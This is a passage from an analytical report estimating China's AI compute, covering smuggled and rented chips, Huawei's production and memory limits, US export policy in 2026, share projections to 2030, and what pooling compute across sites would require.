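
Smuggling is the least certain source of the compute inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as SpaceXAI used at the time.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI makes two estimates of the total, one from cases in which chips disappear from legal channels and one from the market where dealers resell them. Each uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

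The diversion estimate starts with a database of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this (a calculation):

- American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. This comes to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of the hardware did.
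- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, which is not proof that the chips went there.

Epoch AI then reduces the total, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and adds a separate uncertainty for each large case. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted compute, so it multiplies the detected amount by about four to include undetected smuggling. The result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Dividing 530,000 by four gives about 130,000 H100e of real, detected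 smuggling, less than half of the alleged total.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI bases its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). The main text of its report gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%. Total smuggling would be ten times the detected amount at a 10% detection rate, but only 1.25 times at 80%.

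The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year. For April to July 2025, when H20 sales were banned, Epoch AI allows for much larger dealers because the Financial Times reported that one company had sold almost $400 million of chips.

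Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and raises the estimate to cover the rest. This method gives about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have independent errors. Several cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

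### How the smuggling estimates compare

Epoch AI's estimate is the highest of three. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counted those chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents and added its own estimate for 2025.

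| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | – | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 216,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The figures are medians, so Epoch AI's figures for the two years do not add up exactly to its total. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100e.

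The estimates are closer in the number of chips than in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in better chips. For 2025, it assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell family, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The evidence favours Epoch AI's assumption. The Financial Times found that Blackwell chips were the most sought-after and widely available in China's grey market, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of them from April 2025.

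The three estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from CNAS's, and Epoch AI's resale method takes several assumptions from CNAS. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public.

Trade data is a more independent check. The $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report (a calculation). The gap covers one route over two years, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e is plausible. C4ADS searched shipping documents for named chips and found only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. It says this almost certainly understates the volume,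 because it could count only chips named in the available documents.

### The total inside China

Based on Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, or about 1.9 million including the median smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's three figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, or 2.0 million with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate in place of ChinaTalk's. All four totals are this report's calculations.

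The table shows how the total changes across Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. Everything except the smuggled amounts is a calculation.

| Smuggled | Total in China | Share of 20 million sold worldwide | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9% | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% | 57% |

Smuggling therefore affects China's total more than any other uncertainty about the chips inside the country. At the top of the interval, most of China's compute is smuggled, and the total is nearly twice what it is at the bottom. Even that total is little more than half of Google's 5 million H100e.

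A Chinese official figure gives a rough check on the estimates above. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, a government speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit (calculations), but the reader did not specify which. The higher number would fit the estimates, while the lower one would suggest that the official count misses many chips or that the estimates are too high.

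These totals cover chips that China has acquired, some of which may not be running. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because Nvidia does not service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many of them can work in large clusters, because it is not known how well other engineers can repair them.

### Compute rented abroad

By renting abroad, Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips that they cannot legally buy. In December 2025, for example, the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. These chips equal about 38,000 H100e (a calculation). American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the region's compute to serve Chinese customers, who have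 reserved it for five to seven years.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up likely ranges for known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

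King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, estimating that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could rent to anyone, so it would be China's share only if Chinese companies rented all of it. King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts the chips owned by Chinese companies and by firms that don't rent out compute, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller owners lowers the figure to 9 million. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

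The 1.9 million H100e inside China and the 670,000 to 1.03 million that are rented add up to 2.6 to 2.9 million, or 13% to 15% of the world's compute (a calculation). A companion article by Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models and arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared their numbers only after finishing. Corvino calls his method less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

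Chinese companies can probably use the chips they rent abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad. But the chips that need to exchange data quickly can all be in one data centre, wherever the engineers sit. Distance is a bigger obstacle to combining chips in Malaysia with chips in China for a single run. Chinese rules on sending user data out of the country may also limit what companies can train abroad.

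Rented compute is also less useful to a national effort than to a company. The Chinese government has no power over Oracle's chips in Johor, and the United States could restrict the rentals. A Chinese national effort could therefore rely on the 1.9 million H100e inside the country, but could lose access to the rest when that compute was most needed.

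## How China's share could change by 2030

China had about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To keep that share, it needs to get about a tenth of the new compute added worldwide each year. If the world's total reaches 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, China would need to add roughly 2 to 4 million that year (our calculation). Chinese factories cannot make that much yet, so for the next few years China's share will depend mostly on how many foreign chips it can get. Later it will depend more on how quickly Chinese chipmaking improves.

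### Chips made and performance per chip

The compute a chip maker supplies is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. The table compares Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for Nvidia and for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker. The last column and row are calculations.

| | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 0.59 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |
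| Nvidia's advantage | 3.9× | 26× | 6.6× |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast, so Nvidia supplies about 26 times as much compute. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei supplies 6% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100e. The American total is also higher than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon make chips too.

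Rated speeds probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The Ascend 910C is rated at 77% of an H100's performance, but researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek measured about 60%. Large training runs are harder still. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### Why memory is the limit now

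Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's 1.5 million chips shows how few depend on Chinese-made HBM:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a cheaper and slower kind of memory.
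- 430,000 older 910Cs use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese-made HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use HBM smuggled in 2026.

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The chip helps Huawei keep production up while HBM is scarce, but it suits fewer tasks.

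The research firm SemiAnalysis expects China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to increase the silicon wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, it could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is a low baseline because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China supplied to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

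### Why manufacturing becomes the limit later

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage into two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

These figures count only the Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM, which is why the 2026 gap is much larger than 26-fold. That gap shrinks as China makes more memory, while the 26-fold gap grows because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's.

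Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC does, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last until at least 2030.

Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each chip, using either larger dies (single pieces of silicon) or more dies in one package. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone-sized dies working, only 12% of the largest AI dies would work. In July 2025, Epoch AI put SMIC's yield, the fraction of chips that work, below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Packaging several dies and memory stacks together adds chances of failure, and each failure wastes more parts.

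### What Huawei promises for 2028 and 2030

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with four times the performance of the 950. Denser transistors would raise performance by only about 20%, which implies that larger dies and packages would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.3. The 970 would come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind.

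Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of processor circuits for 2030. It calls the technique LogicFolding and is trying it first in phone chips, which are smaller and run much cooler. China is strong in chip packaging, and export controls don't cover most of the tools needed to bond two layers. But Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, probably made with a process that packs transistors much more densely.

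Huawei is more competitive at connecting chips. It plans to link 8,192 of them in one system in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Linking chips adds no rated compute, but it could help a Chinese project get more out of weak chips. But messages between distant chips have to share parts of the network, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the system handles this traffic.

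Epoch AI also estimates an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which works out to at least 13 times its 2026 output. This would still be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because it depends on a future chip whose specifications Huawei has not released.

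### Export policy in December 2026

The United States still bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but it has made an exception for the H200, which is two generations behind the latest family. President Trump announced the exception in December 2025, and the Commerce Department has reviewed each export application individually since January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include limiting shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers and having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

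Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached Chinese data centres. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing has restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let some H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences. The United States had apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

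By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes a newer B300 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number is too high.

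On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later, an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' renting of compute abroad, which earlier rules had largely allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's rental in Japan is about 50 times that threshold (a calculation). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Operators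 that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule could deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than the H200 halt. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had forecast that rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The loss depends on enforcement. Chinese laboratories are already turning to domestic chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

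Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two governments have not settled any of these disputes over chips. In Shenzhen they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China has threatened countermeasures against the rental rule, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals used in chipmaking. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

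American policy could loosen again. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of sales to China, resigned in November over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips. Nvidia reinstated him after Trump lobbied for his return.

### What large sales of American chips would do

When Trump announced the H200 decision, nobody knew how many chips China would get. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. That would give China more compute in one year than it could produce domestically in any year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s equal three million H100e, which works out to about one and a half times all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei's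 output would still be well below three million H100e in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, which supports McGuire's conclusion.

Chinese companies might not have been able to pay for so many chips. McGuire says American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centres as their Chinese competitors, but thinks this was mainly because the Chinese companies had no advanced chips to buy. Low revenue may also limit them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

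Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that the sales would slow Chinese chipmaking. They say each Nvidia chip sold there would replace a Huawei chip, leaving Huawei with less revenue to invest and fewer customers to help it improve its products. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) rejected this argument when Washington was considering sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. IFP argued that Huawei would still sell every chip it could make, because it cannot meet Chinese demand, and that Beijing would restrict imports where necessary to protect Huawei's market.

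In 2026 Beijing held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, which supports the second point. The reply is weaker on software. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia's software improved because leading laboratories pushed its chips hard and exposed their faults. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and they have more reason to if they can't get Nvidia chips. The controls may improve Huawei's software even as they limit its output. That would be a drawback of the controls, but better software cannot make up for a 26-fold gap in rated compute.

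In IFP's scenarios for 2026, China's share of the world's new compute also depends heavily on exports. With no exports and no smuggling, China would get about 2%. If it smuggled 4% of American production, it would get about 6%. If Nvidia could sell B30As and made as large a share of its sales in China as before the controls, China would get about 16%. These percentages are calculated from IFP's figures.

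### Electricity, lithography and American construction

China has several times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States, according to IFP, while some American data centres wait years for a grid connection. But this electricity helps only if China has chips to use it. If they used 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, as Huawei's Horinger data centre does, all the AI chips that China makes in 2026 would need about 2.3 GW (a calculation), only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Power would matter more in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, because one year's chip production would need 25 to 38 GW without better efficiency (a calculation). China could probably supply that more easily than the United States.

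Advanced lithography machines made in China would remove a more important limit. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the most advanced machines, and export controls keep them out of China. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to make its own before 2030. SMIC can still make somewhat denser chips with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower, costs more and risks more defects. Even if a Chinese machine worked in 2029, SMIC would need time to install many of them and raise yields, so the effect on China's share would come mostly in the 2030s.

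Slow construction in the United States could help China sooner. If new American chips had to wait for power, China's share of running compute could rise even while its share of sales fell. In an April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but would probably not derail the build-out. Keeping China's share steady would take a much larger slowdown. If China added 1.6 million H100e in a year from its own factories and smuggling, its share would hold only if the rest of the world added no more than about 15 million, roughly half of what it was likely to add in 2026 (a calculation).

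### What a Taiwan crisis would do

A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would cut off most of the world's new AI chips. American companies would keep the chips they already had, while SMIC could continue to supply Huawei. Suppose the world had 50 million H100e when production stopped, with 3.5 million of them in China. If only China then added chips, at its 2026 rate of 1.1 million H100e a year, its share would rise from 7% to about 11% in two years. Even that increase assumes Chinese factories could still get the foreign tools and materials they need.

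The wider economic damage would probably be worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a trade split. The figure covers whole economies, so it doesn't predict either country's AI compute. But a government would have less money for a national AI effort during such a shock, and many other industries would need the chips that China could still make.

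### When China's share would fall, hold steady or rise

The table shows how China's share at the end of 2026 depends on where its new chips come from. It starts with 1.9 million H100e in China and assumes a world total of 50 million, the middle of the expected range. Each row includes the sources above it, except that the three million H200s replace the 600,000. All the totals and shares are calculations.

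| Source of new chips in 2026 | Total in China | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production only | 3.0 million | 6% |
| Plus smuggling at the 2025 rate | 3.5 million | 7% |
| Plus the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 4.1 million | 8% |
| Three million H200s, as in McGuire's scenario | 6.5 million | 13% |

China's share is therefore probably falling. The second row is closest to what happened in 2026. To hold its share steady, China would have needed about 1.3 million H200s (a calculated figure) on top of the chips it produced and smuggled, and it would need more each year as the world's total grows.

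China's share would keep falling through 2028 if the United States kept its present controls and enforced them reasonably well. Nvidia's expected production in 2026 and 2028 would bring the world's total to about 140 million H100e, even without counting production in 2027 or any other company's chips. If China doubled its 3.5 million H100e by 2028, it would have 5% of that total (calculations).

China's share is less certain by 2030. If Huawei reached the optimistic estimate of 12 to 18 million H100e a year while Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei would make 11% to 15% of the two companies' combined compute, enough for China's share to start rising from its low point. If Nvidia doubled its output in those two years, Huawei would make only 6% to 8% (calculations). A large and lasting rise before 2030 would therefore probably require either a long interruption of chip production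 in Taiwan or millions of American chips a year, which the United States would have to allow and China would have to accept.

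## What pooling takes, and how far China has pooled its compute

To pool compute, a project needs the right to use other owners' chips and the networks and software to make those chips work together. Chinese companies have made real progress on the networks and software. There is little sign that the Chinese government has used its power to give a single project access to other owners' chips.

### Why a training run needs constant communication

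Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate gradients, which are proposed adjustments to every parameter that would make the model predict the text better. The chips must average their gradients and apply the result before the next step can begin.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators split each layer across many chips. Many times within one step, those chips have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If every layer had to wait that long, the chips would be idle most of the time, so chips that share a layer have to sit close together.

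Two distant sites can still share a run if each holds a complete copy of the model and processes half of every batch. They then exchange gradients once per step. LongCat 2.0, the model that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, gives a realistic size for an example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Tech Buzz China estimates that training it on 35 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) took about 33 days. Suppose that each step covered 100 million tokens. The run then had 350,000 steps of about eight seconds each. At two bytes per gradient, each of the two sites would have to send the other:

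1.6 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 3.2 terabytes per step

3.2 terabytes ÷ 8 seconds = 400 gigabytes per second, or 3.2 terabits per second

Dedicated fibre-optic lines can carry that much, but few places have them ready. A 100-gigabit line would take more than four minutes to send each step's gradients, so the 33-day run would take nearly three years (calculations).

### Training with less communication

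Sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the example would need only about 6 gigabits per second on average. A 100-gigabit line would be busy for about four minutes of every hour (calculations).

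The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. In the original experiments, training across eight groups of chips lost almost nothing, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. Google later tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. That is encouraging for pooling scattered chips, though 10 billion parameters is still less than a hundredth of LongCat's size.

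Companies with fast private networks have trained much larger models across several sites than anyone is known to have trained over ordinary internet connections. Google did so with Gemini Ultra in 2023 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5 in 2025, but neither disclosed how many chips each site contributed. The largest documented run over ordinary internet connections is probably Covenant-72B (2026), a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Tech Buzz China puts LongCat's training at 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times as many.

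China's Future Network Test Facility, an experimental network for this kind of work, began operating in December 2025 and connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of fibre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre company Introl. The network supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Without the size of the model and the number of chips at each site, this figure is weak evidence that China could train a leading model across several cities, since a small model is easy to train this way.

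### Work that scatters easily

Most of a project's work doesn't need all its chips in one place. Researchers can run separate experiments in separate data centres, and a copy of a finished model can answer users from any site with enough chips to hold it.

Much of the training that follows the main run can also be split across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. According to Tech Buzz China, the chips spend most of this time generating attempts, which independent copies of the model can do anywhere. The sites only have to send back their attempts and receive updated parameters from time to time. Fine-tuning on worked examples is harder to split, because every step changes the parameters across the whole cluster.

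Tech Buzz China estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory spends developing a model. A national project could therefore put one large group of matching chips on the final run and leave most other chips where they are. It would still need many months of control over what those other chips do.

### Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips

A pooled Chinese project would have to work with many kinds of chips. American designs will supply about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 and Chinese designs most of the rest, according to an IFP forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

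Chips from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats. DeepSeek, for example, trains its models in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support. To run those models on the 910C, DeepSeek has converted them to 8-bit integers. Huawei's newer 950 series supports the original format, so this particular problem will fade.

The difference in speed will last longer. Tech Buzz China estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C or 950DT. At that ratio, adding 50,000 Ascends to a cluster of 10,000 GB300s would give it six times as many chips but make training at most 50% to 63% faster. Even that gain requires matching each chip's workload to its speed, because otherwise the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

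The GB300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT in raw arithmetic, but its lead is larger in training, where a rated H100e of Huawei compute is only 50% to 63% as fast as a rated H100e of Nvidia compute. In inference, the GB300 is only about three times as fast as the 950DT, because memory matters more than arithmetic. These ratios come from a model of the hardware, not from side-by-side tests, but they suggest that China would lose least by using Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips for inference.

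DiLoCo-type methods could help a project use both Nvidia and Huawei chips to train a model. An Nvidia site and a Huawei site could each train a copy of the model with its own software and exchange only the changes to the parameters. But Tech Buzz China finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips.

Chinese companies have concentrated on the simpler approach of giving each kind of chip separate jobs. SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have software that does this. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has bought XCore Sigma, which develops software to help AI chips from different makers run efficiently, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

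### What Huawei's linked systems achieve

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors to work as one large machine. It is about the right size to serve a model as large as DeepSeek V4 without repeatedly moving data between small servers.

Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 systems of this generation into operation, ServerNews reports. If each has all 384 chips, together they contain about 295,000 H100e (a calculation). But the systems have different owners and the fast connections run only within each system, so they do not form a single pool.

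Larger machines are on the way. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the Dawning 8000, a Chinese-made cluster of 100,000 chips that the computer maker Sugon presented at a Shanghai conference in July. Huawei showed its 8,192-chip Atlas 950 at the same conference. A conference exhibit isn't evidence of how well a machine performs in a long training run.

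Meituan's LongCat is better evidence. Meituan grouped its chips into units of up to 48 machines. It says the special connections between those units made training about 30% faster, and that it finished without having to return to an earlier version of the model. Tech Buzz China finds the account technically feasible but couldn't verify it, and Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked. LongCat performs well below the leading models.

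Tech Buzz China estimates that the main training run for Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much more capable Chinese model, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on faults and efficiency. The same number of GB300s would need about five days.

A project of K3's size, including experiments, could run on 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips if it had them for much of a year. That works out to about 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, which one large Chinese company could assemble without help. China would need a national pool only for a much bigger project.

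### Who holds China's chips

No Chinese company publishes a full count of its AI chips, so the available information comes from satellite images, company statements and leaks. The table lists some of the larger known amounts. Epoch AI estimated the H100e figures for the Ulanqab and Horinger sites, and the others are calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

| Company | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
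| ByteDance (uncertain) | Ascend 910Cs in Ulanqab | 123,000 | Running |
| Huawei | Ascend chips in Horinger | 81,000 | Running |
| Z.ai | Over 100,000 Chinese chips for inference | 34,000–77,000 if Ascend 910Bs or 910Cs | Running |
| Tencent | 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan | 38,000 | Rented |
| Meituan | 50,000 Chinese chips, probably similar to the Ascend 910B | 17,000 | Used for LongCat |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascend chips | 8,000–12,000 | Allocated by mid-2026 |
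| DeepSeek | 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 78,000 | Planned |

The largest amount is also one of the least certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance as the owner and user of a campus that the data-centre company VNET built in Inner Mongolia, but labels this speculative. ByteDance also uses the Oracle cluster in Malaysia, which may be larger. If Epoch AI is right about Ulanqab, ByteDance's compute at that site is about 3.5% of the roughly 3.5 million H100e that were probably in China by the end of 2026 (a calculation). By comparison, OpenAI used about 15% of American compute a year earlier. ByteDance's share of Chinese compute must be higher than 3.5%, since it has other data centres, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

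Alibaba and the state-owned carrier China Telecom have opened a data centre with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips, according to Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*. The state telecoms companies have been building clusters this large for some time. China Telecom's Shanghai branch was launching one in January 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024).

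DeepSeek has a small chip fleet relative to its reputation. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a leaked conversation that the company had been given about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, not counting the Nvidia chips DeepSeek already had. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 (a calculation). DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no plans to train on them, so even this order would not produce a giant training cluster.

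### What the state's computing programmes do

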